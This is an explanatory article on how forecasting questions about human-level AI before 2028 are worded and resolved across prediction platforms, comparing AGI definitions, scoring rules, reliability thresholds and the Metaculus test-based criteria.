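# Forecasting questions on human-level AI before 2028: how they are worded, and what counts as broadly recognised

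## What a forecasting question is and how it is settled

A forecasting question asks whether, or when, some future event will happen, and people answer it with probabilities. Its resolution criteria are the written rules that set which outcome will count as true and on what evidence. The resolver is whoever applies those rules, which may be a person, a panel, a company or a voting system. Since at least 2020, forecasters have worked on questions about human-level AI, meaning AI that matches humans across cognitive tasks. Most of these questions use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition, and many ask about 1 January 2028.

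Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* is a typical example. Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events, and each question there is a market. The opening paragraph of this one describes AGI as AI that can apply its intelligence to a wide variety of problems, "much like a human being", and can "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". Under the one-sentence rule that follows, the market resolves Yes if "such a system is created and publicly announced before January 1st 2028".

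That sentence joins two conditions, and either can hold without the other. Suppose a company announces in December 2027 that it has built AGI, and most academics disagree. The two sides then dispute whether "such a system" exists, and the rule names nobody to decide. Or suppose a laboratory builds a system that fits the description in the autumn of 2027 but does not announce it until March 2028. Read literally, the rule resolves the market No, although the system was built in time. One commenter on the market expects such secrecy, because companies near AGI will have more reason to hide their methods from competitors. Perhaps the most likely case is that a company releases a very capable model and never calls it AGI. It is unclear whether the rule requires an announcement of the system or an announcement that it is AGI.

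The definition also has gaps. It includes the ability to "learn quickly, and learn from experience", and traders on a related market, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, argued about whether this requires continual learning, meaning that a system keeps learning from its work after its developers have finished training it. One trader held that an AI able to step into a remote job would not meet the definition without continual learning. Another thought the remote job was a harder standard than the definition. In November 2025 a moderator tied the 2028 market to another market with fuller rules. If that market resolves No, the 2028 market will too, but a Yes would only open a discussion.

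### The platforms

How much a rule leaves open depends partly on who writes it and what is at stake. Anyone can write a market on Manifold. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, the market's creator also resolves it, using their own judgment, though moderators can overturn the result. Traders bet mana, a currency they cannot convert to cash.

Metaculus is a forecasting site without betting. Forecasters submit probabilities, and the site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Staff write many of the questions, users propose others for moderators to edit, and only administrators resolve them. Some tournaments pay cash prizes for accuracy.

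Two of the platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, take real money. Kalshi's *How are prediction markets regulated?* describes the company as a financial exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US federal agency. The company's own experts write the rules, according to Kalshi's *Where are market rules?* Polymarket sells shares that pay $1 if they win and nothing if they lose. It publishes rules with each market and can add clarifications later. On its international site, anyone can propose an outcome, and if it is disputed repeatedly, holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on it.

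The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by the US research organisation RAND, collected probabilities from analysts and members of the public to inform policy research. Its team wrote the questions and decided the answers. Participants did not bet, although some earned rewards or a monthly stipend. The programme has ended, and its archive holds 298 scored questions.

### The parts of a question

On any platform, a complete question has a headline, definitions, a deadline, a source of evidence, a resolver and some fine print. Most people read the headline, but Polymarket warns its users that the title only describes the question and the rules determine how it resolves. For example, a Kalshi market that the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare reproduces as *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* resolves Yes if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI. A trader who reads only the headline would think the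 bet is on OpenAI achieving AGI rather than announcing it. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* requires moderators to check that the headline makes neither a stronger nor a weaker claim than the criteria beneath it.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend checking definitions with the political scientist Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future perfectly could say, with no further discussion, whether its criteria came true. One of the failures Metaculus lists is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", since nobody has settled how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. The Manifold market also fails, because a clairvoyant could describe every AI system of 2027 in full and still not know which of them can "theoretically" perform any intellectual task.

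Deadlines can be unclear. The creator of Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, a market that uses a scored definition of AGI, had to explain that "by" 2027 meant before 2027 began, so a release in July 2027 would be too late. The rules of a very small Manifold market, *Will AGI AI be released after 2027*, conflict because it resolves Yes if an announcement comes after 31 December 2027, but No if none has come by that day. Time zones also matter. Metaculus uses Coordinated Universal Time unless a question specifies otherwise, so an event at six in the evening on 31 December 2027 in San Francisco would count as happening in 2028.

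The source of evidence may be a dataset, a company's statement or news coverage in general. The question writer has to decide whether the question is about what the source reports or about whether something is true, with the source only as evidence. Metaculus assumes by default that forecasters are trying to predict the true answer, and it replaces a source that has become inadequate, unless the question is expressly about what that source publishes. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, each contract names its source, and Kalshi itself applies the rules to what the source reports. The choice matters a lot for AGI, because a company's claim to have built it can be entirely false.

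A question's fine print deals with borderline cases. Under the rules of the RAND programme's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), an official's statement that "this is practically AGI" would not have counted. Neither would a French official's statement crediting the United States with AGI, since the government had to claim the achievement for its own country. The relevant date was that of the declaration, regardless of when the system had been running. If the fine print doesn't cover a case, the resolver may have to annul the question, which cancels it without an outcome and leaves every forecast on it unscored.

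### Formats, and how to get a number for "before 2028"

The simplest format is a yes/no question with a deadline. Platforms often list several of these with successive deadlines. The copy of Kalshi's OpenAI market showed a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027 and a 26% chance of one before 2028, which implies an 11% chance of an announcement during 2027.

A second format asks when something will first happen. Forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates, and the total before a given day is the probability that the event happens before that day. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) uses this format, with a range that runs to 2200. The site summarises such forecasts by the median, which has half the probability on either side, and the two quartiles, which have a quarter of the probability before the first and a quarter after the second.

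During 2026 Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 for this question, with quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The start of 2028 falls between the median and the upper quartile, so the probability of "before 2028" was between 50% and 75%. The upper quartile is 790 days after the median, and 1 January 2028 is 120 days after the median. Spreading the 25% evenly over the 790 days gives a rough estimate of 50% + 25% × 120/790, or about 54%. The real figure was probably a little higher, since the forecast probability per day falls towards later dates.

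The same page listed a companion question about the first "general" AI system, without the word "weakly", which had a more demanding definition. Its lower quartile was 26 March 2028, so the probability of "before 2028" was below 25%. The platform's forecasts for the two questions therefore differed widely for the same date, presumably mostly because the definitions differed.

The third format lists several years, only one of which can resolve Yes. Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* has this form, and its creator had to point out that if AGI comes in 2027, the answer for 2028 is No. The probability for "before 2028" is the sum of the probabilities for the earlier years. In Manifold's thinly traded *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI*, 2024 and 2025 once stood at 3% each, 2026 at 9% and 2027 at 6%, for a total of 21%. Reading the 6% as the chance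 of AGI before 2028 would have understated that chance by a factor of more than three.

### Scoring a forecast

Once a question has an outcome, a platform can measure how good the forecasts were. The RAND programme used the Brier score, which for a single yes/no question is the squared difference between the forecast probability f and the outcome o, where o is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

Brier score = (f − o)²

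A lower Brier score is better, and scores are averaged over many questions (University of Virginia Library, *A Brief on Brier Scores*). A forecaster who gives a 15% chance to AGI before 2028, a probability at which the Manifold market has traded, scores 0.15², or 0.0225, if the question resolves No and 0.85², or 0.7225, if it resolves Yes. A forecaster who gives 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. If someone believes the probability is p and reports f, their expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when f equals p. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. Metaculus ranks its forecasters with a different proper rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows that this rule punishes confident mistakes far more heavily. Under both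 rules, the probability to report is that of the event in the resolution criteria. A forecaster who expects a company to declare AGI prematurely in 2027 should therefore give a high probability on a question about declarations, even if they believe human-level AI is decades off.

### Four kinds of criterion

The criteria in AGI questions fall into four kinds, according to what has to happen for a Yes.

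A question with a test criterion resolves when an AI system passes named tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its rules from Metaculus. Its tests include a two-hour Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person.

A question with a work criterion resolves when AI can replace human workers at a stated range of jobs or tasks. In Manifold's specific-year market, for example, it must commonly make sense to use an artificial worker instead of hiring a human.

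A question with an announcement criterion resolves when a specified speaker says AGI has been achieved. The speaker is OpenAI in the Kalshi market and a national government in the RAND question.

A recognition criterion resolves a forecasting question when a stated group largely agrees that human-level AI exists. Manifold's poll market is a simple example, in which the group is whoever answers the creator's yearly poll.

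Question writers often combine several criteria. Manifold's *Will AI be officially recognized as ‘AGI’* before the end of 2027 requires an announcement by a major AI company, a general consensus among independent experts, and certain test results.

Announcements are the easiest of these to check, but the RAND question shows their drawback. It did not depend on whether the technical community agreed that AGI existed, and forecasters were told to consider governments' political incentives. An unfounded claim by a minister would have been enough to resolve it. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a question misaligned when its literal wording diverges from its intent. The post accepts proxies that closely track the real outcome, such as credible media reports used to resolve an election market. An announcement of AGI has no equivalent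 of the vote count on which those reports are based.

Questions at the other end ask what people want to know, but nobody can readily answer them. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection written for the funder Open Philanthropy, includes one on how long after the first AI that could automate 65% of current labour an equally capable model will become free and open-source. The list marks this question as unresolvable with a reasonable amount of effort. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, but it makes exceptions for important ones.

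Adding detail to the criteria does not reliably help. In the discussion of *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the more precisely an author tries to define the criteria, the more likely they are to diverge from the headline, and gave a Kalshi market on student loan forgiveness as an example. Manifold's founding pitch, *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold*, compared the insistence on objective criteria to a drunk searching under the streetlight because the light is better there, and proposed letting the market's creator decide. Metaculus breaks a vague question into several narrow ones, each of which a clairvoyant could answer, or, for the questions it considers most important, uses a Resolution Council, a person or small group with authority to decide. A council can apply a rule written in ordinary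 language, but forecasters must then predict its members' judgment as well as the progress of AI.

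## What "human-level" can mean: which humans, which tasks, how many

Whoever writes the resolution criteria for a question about "human-level AI across cognitive tasks" has to decide which humans the AI must match, which tasks count, how many of those tasks it must perform, how reliably it must succeed, and whether one system must perform all the required tasks. If tests settle the question, the criteria also need a rule for combining the results.

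The AI researcher Shane Legg, who independently coined the term AGI in 2001, described it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg co-wrote, notes that this wording leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?".

### Three definitions

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale, the levels of AGI. They rate a system's performance on a task by its rank among adults who have the relevant skill. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, an Exceptional one reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman one outperforms everybody. Emerging, the level below Competent, covers systems equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A Competent AGI must be at least Competent at most cognitive tasks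 and may be much better at some.

A question writer who borrows this scale must name the level. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI", so a question asking for any level of AGI on the scale would already have resolved Yes. Yet *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the same framework rated current systems as Competent narrow AI, not any level of genuine AGI. The ratings are easy to confuse because the framework rates language models Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays, but Emerging overall.

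The second definition comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that does at least as well as a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper scores AI models on ten domains taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built up from a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI. *A Definition of AGI* gives scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

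| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

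The tasks resemble those in psychologists' tests of people. In one, the system has to list as many uses of a pencil as possible, and in another it has to give the ending of a story the user showed it the day before. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues call its profile "jagged".

The third definition, top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), comes from forecasting models that Ryan Greenblatt developed in 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and adapting to new situations. Given enough resources, it could automate almost all the mental work that people do remotely.

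| Definition | Comparison human | Tasks | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Median adult with the relevant skill | Non-physical, including learning new skills | Most, with no percentage |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains | All, for a score of 100% |
| TED-AI | Best professionals | Cognitive, including learning new skills | Virtually all |

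Two imaginary systems show how much these definitions can disagree. The first works as well as a leading lawyer, programmer or mathematician but forgets everything when a conversation ends. It cannot score above 90% on the Hendrycks definition, and it is not TED-AI because it cannot keep a new skill. Whether it is Competent AGI is arguable, because it manages most tasks, but on the DeepMind scale a general system should be able to learn new skills, and Morris and colleagues leave open whether any particular task should be required.

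The second system has the abilities of one very capable all-round graduate, including memory. It could score 100% under the Hendrycks definition, and so count as human-level, while falling far short of TED-AI. It might also fall short of Competent AGI, because that level compares it with translators at translating and with accountants at accounting, and an all-round graduate would do worse than the median professional at many such tasks.

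### The comparison human

Percentiles depend on who is in the sample. Most adults worldwide cannot read Korean, so an AI that understands a few sentences of it beats the median adult. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only people who have the skill. For example, they would compare an AI's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

DeepMind's more recent *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different comparison group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school degree. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning.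 The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. People and AI systems would take the same tests under the same conditions, and the resulting cognitive profile would show the share of people the system outperforms on each faculty.

For specialist knowledge, this is probably an easier standard than the 2023 one. The proposed tests of memory include medical and legal knowledge, and the median adult with a high-school education knows much less medicine than the median doctor. But the system must do well on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues describe one profile that is above the median on every faculty and another that is at the 99th percentile on every faculty.

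Few people match even the weaker profile. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (2 to the power of 10) would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the actual share is larger, but most people would still fail. A question that requires "median human performance in every domain" therefore sets a higher standard than a median human would meet.

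The "well-educated adult" in the Hendrycks definition is also a higher standard than the phrase suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, which a college degree does not guarantee. The sample questions cover the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, calculus and musical rhythm. Many graduates would presumably lose points. Burnell and colleagues cite this definition as an example of existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI, which they say lack robust comparisons with human performance.

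A headline that says only "human-level" could refer to ordinary humans or to experts. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, from Keep the Future Human, reserves "full" AGI for systems at or above the level of top human experts. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* separates the two cases. In one of its trajectories, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks, and in the next it outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

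### Mental and physical tasks

Most definitions leave out physical work. Morris and colleagues say physical ability makes a system more general, but they don't require it for AGI. They contrast this with a proposal by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of whose five tests for AGI is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which would require a robot body. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Marcus, exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than "its actuators or sensors".

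The line between cognitive and physical abilities is not clear-cut. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the Hendrycks domains with a standard list of 16 broad human abilities and finds that the domains omit six physical or sensory ones. They still include sight, hearing, reaction time and the speed of moving a mouse pointer. Burnell and colleagues describe their ten faculties as cognitive, but they place control of a body or robotic parts under the faculty of generation. They add that a system may not need every human sense to behave intelligently. A question writer who adopted their faculties would need to specify whether a system without a body loses marks.

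The decision can outweigh everything else in a score. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a measure of generality in which the average of the cognitive domains counts for half and sensory and motor ability for the other half:

generality = 0.5 × cognitive average + 0.5 × sensorimotor score

An AI with perfect cognitive scores and no sensorimotor ability gets 0.5. On the Hendrycks definition, an AI without a body can score 100%.

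### Most, virtually all and all

Morris and colleagues clearly intend "most" tasks to mean more than a bare majority. They expect the required share to be "a very high percentage" but probably below 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They mention 90% as a possible rule but decline to adopt it. They also allow testers to presume that a system is general once it passes "the majority" of a suitable benchmark, and they say that one task that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to show that it is not AGI. A resolver relying only on this paper could defend quite different verdicts on the same AI.

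The stronger phrases are no more exact. *AGI*, a brief from the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives the common definition as matching humans across "the vast majority of cognitive tasks". The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, uses "virtually all", and a reader of its blog objected that it had not defined "virtually" in measurable terms.

Choosing a percentage solves only part of the problem, because a type of work counts for more when the list splits it into more entries. If "doing accounts" is one entry and writing emails, letters, reports and speeches are four, a system that writes well but cannot do accounts can do 80% of the list. If the four writing tasks are merged into one entry, it can do only 50%.

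Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have a related complaint about the DeepMind scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises. The scale has several levels of performance but only two of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of breadth, based on how many tasks an AI has mastered and how varied they are. A question could then specify a level of breadth, although its writer would still have to say which tasks count.

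### Mean against minimum

The Hendrycks definition does state its weights, so anyone can see what its total hides. An AI with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth scores

9 × 10% + 1 × 0% = 90%

An AI with full marks in nine of ten equally weighted domains and zero in the tenth averages 90%, the same as an AI that scores 90% in every domain. Scoring each AI by its weakest domain instead gives the first 0% and the second 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the first case, with long-term memory storage as the missing domain. They say that such an AI would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total.

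Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a 90% result on processing speed adds nine points to the total even if the system cannot retain anything between sessions, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets one ability make up for the lack of another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are also a choice. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to about 51%.

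*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a minimum rule. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and requires a system's worst result in each family to pass a threshold. Under such a rule, a single faulty test can fail a system that deserves to pass. If each of ten tests wrongly fails a capable system 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A Metaculus question sets a minimum for each task and a higher minimum for the average.

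*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) interprets the Hendrycks definition as requiring parity across the full profile, whatever the average score. A pass mark of 100% on the average amounts to the same requirement, since averaging 100% takes full marks everywhere. If a question writer sets a lower pass mark, a system can reach it without parity in every area.

### The Manifold market with a pass mark of 95%

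Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* lowers the pass mark to just above 95%, which is still high enough to exclude the AI with amnesia. Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points, so a system with perfect scores in nine of them has 90 points and needs more than five from the last. Any system that passes must therefore score more than half marks in every domain. A pass mark of 98% would raise that minimum to 80%, and a pass mark of 90% would remove it.

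An AI can get half marks and still have a serious weakness. Within long-term memory retrieval, Hendrycks and colleagues give four points for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements), and GPT-5 scored zero. An AI that also scored zero on hallucinations but was perfect at everything else would get 96%, and the market would resolve Yes. The same is true of induction, which means working out a hidden rule from examples and is also worth four points. Few people would call either system human-level without reservations.

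The market also has conditions unrelated to the AI's abilities. Customers outside the company must be able to use the system, whereas Morris and colleagues would define AGI by what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. The score must appear within six months of the model's release, so the deadline for a model released on 31 December 2027 would be the end of June 2028.

The market also depends on someone publishing a score, either Hendrycks and colleagues or a third party whose method is "credibly commensurate" with the original. Few people may be willing to do this. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although companies had released much stronger models since, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the original scores. Even if an AI deserves 97%, the literal outcome is No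 unless someone publishes a score in time. Small differences in scoring also matter, and the market's own description puts GPT-5 at 58%, one point above the published total.

One copy of the market gave a 26% chance of a qualifying release before 2028. A later copy gave 19%, and 30% for a release before 2029. Adam Khoja, who co-authored the Hendrycks definition and wrote *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) with Laura Hiscott, gives a 50% chance of a score of 95% or more by that second deadline, the end of 2028. Khoja is presumably more optimistic than the traders about AI progress, but Khoja's forecast is only about the score, while the traders also have to allow for a system that nobody releases or scores in time.

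### How often the system must succeed

An AI that can do a task may not do it every time. Burnell and colleagues warn that asking a system to repeat the same task can produce "wildly different results", especially when the task has many steps. If a system succeeds half the time and each attempt is independent, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and about a 3% chance of succeeding in all five. A criterion that an AI "can" do a task could mean that it succeeds at least once or that it succeeds every time.

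METR measures AI progress at an explicit success rate. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at that rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Sarma and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has a horizon of almost five hours at a 50% success rate. Later models have much longer horizons. A model's horizon is shorter at an 80% success rate, because models fail more often on longer tasks.

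A simple calculation illustrates the gap between a model's horizon at 50% success and its horizon at higher success rates. If the model is equally likely to make a fatal error in every minute of work, and its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). Setting this equal to 0.8 gives t ≈ 0.32h, so a five-hour horizon shrinks to about an hour and 36 minutes at 80% success, and to about four minutes at 99%. These figures are an illustration, not METR's measurements. Real models also fail some short tasks outright, which would widen the gap.

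A clause requiring 80% success can change the date on which a question resolves, even if the rest of the wording stays the same. The right threshold depends on the comparison human, who also makes mistakes. If skilled people succeed 90% of the time, requiring 99% from the AI would demand better than human-level performance.

A system can also perform better in a test than in ordinary use. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, but they thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most users could not write the prompts that produced its best work. Question writers should specify in the resolution criteria whether a specialist may operate the system for the test.

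### Whether one system must do everything

A company might offer one model that excels at mathematics, another that holds fluent conversations and a third that controls a computer. Together they could cover every task on a list, but none would be general. Most definitions refer to "an AI" or "a system", which rules out adding up the achievements of separate products. It is less clear whether the three models would count as one system if the company put them behind a single chat window.

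Burnell and colleagues would test that product as one system, including its tools and modules. They argue that developers often do not disclose how the parts work, that outsiders may be unable to separate them, and that users will meet the whole system anyway. They concede that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software and conditions of the test, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. A memory test that asks for historical dates measures the ability to search instead if the system can look them up on the internet. At a minimum, they say, the people in the comparison should have the same tools.

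Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter about such substitutes. They use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that create an illusion of generality, such as searching for facts that a model cannot reliably recall, or keeping a huge text in working memory because it cannot store new memories. An AI with excellent search could therefore do well under the first approach and poorly under theirs.

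An AI's settings raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. GPT-5 had a "thinking" mode that often took a long time to answer, and several of the speed tests measure reactions, so an AI might need its slow mode for the mathematics and its fast mode for the reaction tests. A strict rule would require the AI to pass every test with the same settings, while a looser one would accept the best result from each mode.

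### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions

In a review for RAND of expert surveys, prediction markets and other AGI forecasts, Sarma and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent disagreement about dates reflects different definitions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (AI that does people's work at least as well as they do) and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question without changing the definition could also move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

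Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when companies deploy it widely, and when it changes the economy and society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Forecasting platforms have to narrow AGI down to something they can check. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those of surveys, since a narrower definition is easier to meet.

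According to the review, differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions when they agree on a definition. The survey figures are good evidence that definitions matter, but they do not measure how much of the disagreement a shared definition would remove. The review is not a systematic survey of the literature, and language models drafted most of its text before the researchers checked it.

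Sarma and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence inconsistently. In their chapter on definitions, it is AI that can carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical human, but in their summary it is machines outperforming humans "at every task". A question based on the first definition could resolve Yes years before one based on the second.

### Whether a fixed list can capture generality

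Morris and colleagues think it impossible to list everything that a sufficiently general intelligence could do, so they would prefer a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* recounts a more basic objection from the AI researcher François Chollet, that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data without giving the system any general ability to reason. An AI could then pass every task on a published list but fail an unfamiliar one.

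This is a strong objection to treating any list as the meaning of AGI, but a weaker one to using a list to settle a forecasting question. If testers can add tasks until the deadline, someone forecasting in 2026 does not know what the AI will have to do in 2027. A sceptical tester can keep adding tasks that the AI fails, so the forecast becomes partly a prediction about the testers. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, likewise contrasts the ten named abilities of the Hendrycks definition with the vagueness of DeepMind's "wide range" of tasks.

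A forecasting question can fix the abilities, their weights and the pass mark in advance while leaving the individual test items open. Hendrycks and colleagues do roughly this. They specify tasks, let testers use the best tests available at the time, and advise rephrasing test questions in case a company has trained its model on them. Burnell and colleagues want private tests and an independent auditor. But they find large gaps in existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and they have published profiles only of hypothetical systems. Nobody can resolve a question that depends on the missing tests until those tests and the human results exist.

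Open test items also allow two careful graders to reach different totals for the same AI. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to judge whether a grader was reasonable. Readers can accept both a 94% from one grader and a 96% from another, but whoever resolves a market with a pass mark of 95% has to choose between them.

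## Criteria that list tests to pass

A question that lists tests and pass marks does not have to define "human-level". The Metaculus questions about the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one each name four tests, and a single system has to pass all four. Metaculus opened the "weakly general" question in January 2020. The harder "general" question was still open in early December 2026, when Metaculus showed an estimate of April 2030.

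### The "weakly general AI" question

The original rules describe the four tests as easy for a typical college-educated person (reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known*, 2020).

One of the four tests is a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest that offered a silver medal for a program that could pass as human in a text conversation. No program ever won the silver medal. The test is an open-ended conversation in which a judge can follow up on any weakness. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on LessWrong, rates it the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one.

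People disagree about whether a system has met this criterion. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, credited OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with passing an equivalent test. Metaculus' administrators read the criterion more strictly. They take "silver" to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in past Loebner contests asked the chatbots trick questions about language. The evidence for GPT-4.5 comes from tests judged by ordinary members of the public.

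The trick questions were Winograd schemas, which the second clause also uses. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy. To meet the clause, a system needs 90% on a robust collection of these, such as WinoGrande, on which people also score at least 90%. Mollick credited GPT-3 (2020) with meeting this clause, which looks too early, since OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported a score below 80% on WinoGrande. Far stronger models have followed, so the clause is probably met, but a resolver would still need a published score.

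The mathematics clause uses the SAT, the American college admissions test. The system must reach the 75th percentile of students, which was a score of 600 in 2016. It must work only from images of the exam pages, so it has to read diagrams as well as do school mathematics. Mollick credited GPT-4 with meeting this requirement. The original rules also required the system's training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams, but AI developers rarely disclose enough about their data for an outsider to check. Later versions omit this limit, so the clause is much easier to resolve but no longer excludes a model trained on the answers.

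The last test is Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game. Using only the screen and the standard controls, the system must learn the game and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. This tests whether it can learn an unfamiliar skill from modest experience. In February 2026 Mollick listed this as the only clause not yet met, and a trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* had earlier bet No partly because of it. Newer models play other games well (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed from screen images alone), so the main obstacle may be that nobody has run the test under the required conditions. It is also not entirely clear what "learn" means here, because the rules limit only hours of play, and a language model has probably read walkthroughs of such an old game.

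The same trader's other reason for betting No was that all four results must come from one unified system. The system must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. Mollick's tally does not meet this requirement, because it credits the conversation to GPT-4.5, the sentences to GPT-3 and the mathematics to GPT-4. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) similarly distinguishes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, from the stronger internal OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra only formalised and verified the solution, so it cannot count among Astra's own abilities.

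The question can be resolved by a direct demonstration or by a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria. It resolves to the date when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judgement comes later. If somebody shows in 2029 that a model announced in 2026 can do everything on the list, the answer could be 2026. A forecaster who thinks current models would pass should put a lot of probability on past dates.

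### The "general AI" question

The harder question sets a lower bar for humans, requiring only that at least some people can do each task. Manifold's copy of the rules begins with a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files. Judges are instructed to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine. The test is meant to expose gaps that a short chat would miss. One demonstration is enough if Metaculus' administrators consider the test well designed. No published test comes close to meeting these conditions.

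The system must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. This tests general robotic ability, and the system can use whatever robot arms and hands it needs. The rules now link to an archived copy of the kit publisher's web page, so testers may need to use an equivalent kit. The robot must be part of the same unified system that takes the other tests. Most of the definitions of AGI discussed earlier leave out physical work, but under this clause, an AI that matched people at every mental task would not resolve the question until it could also assemble the model.

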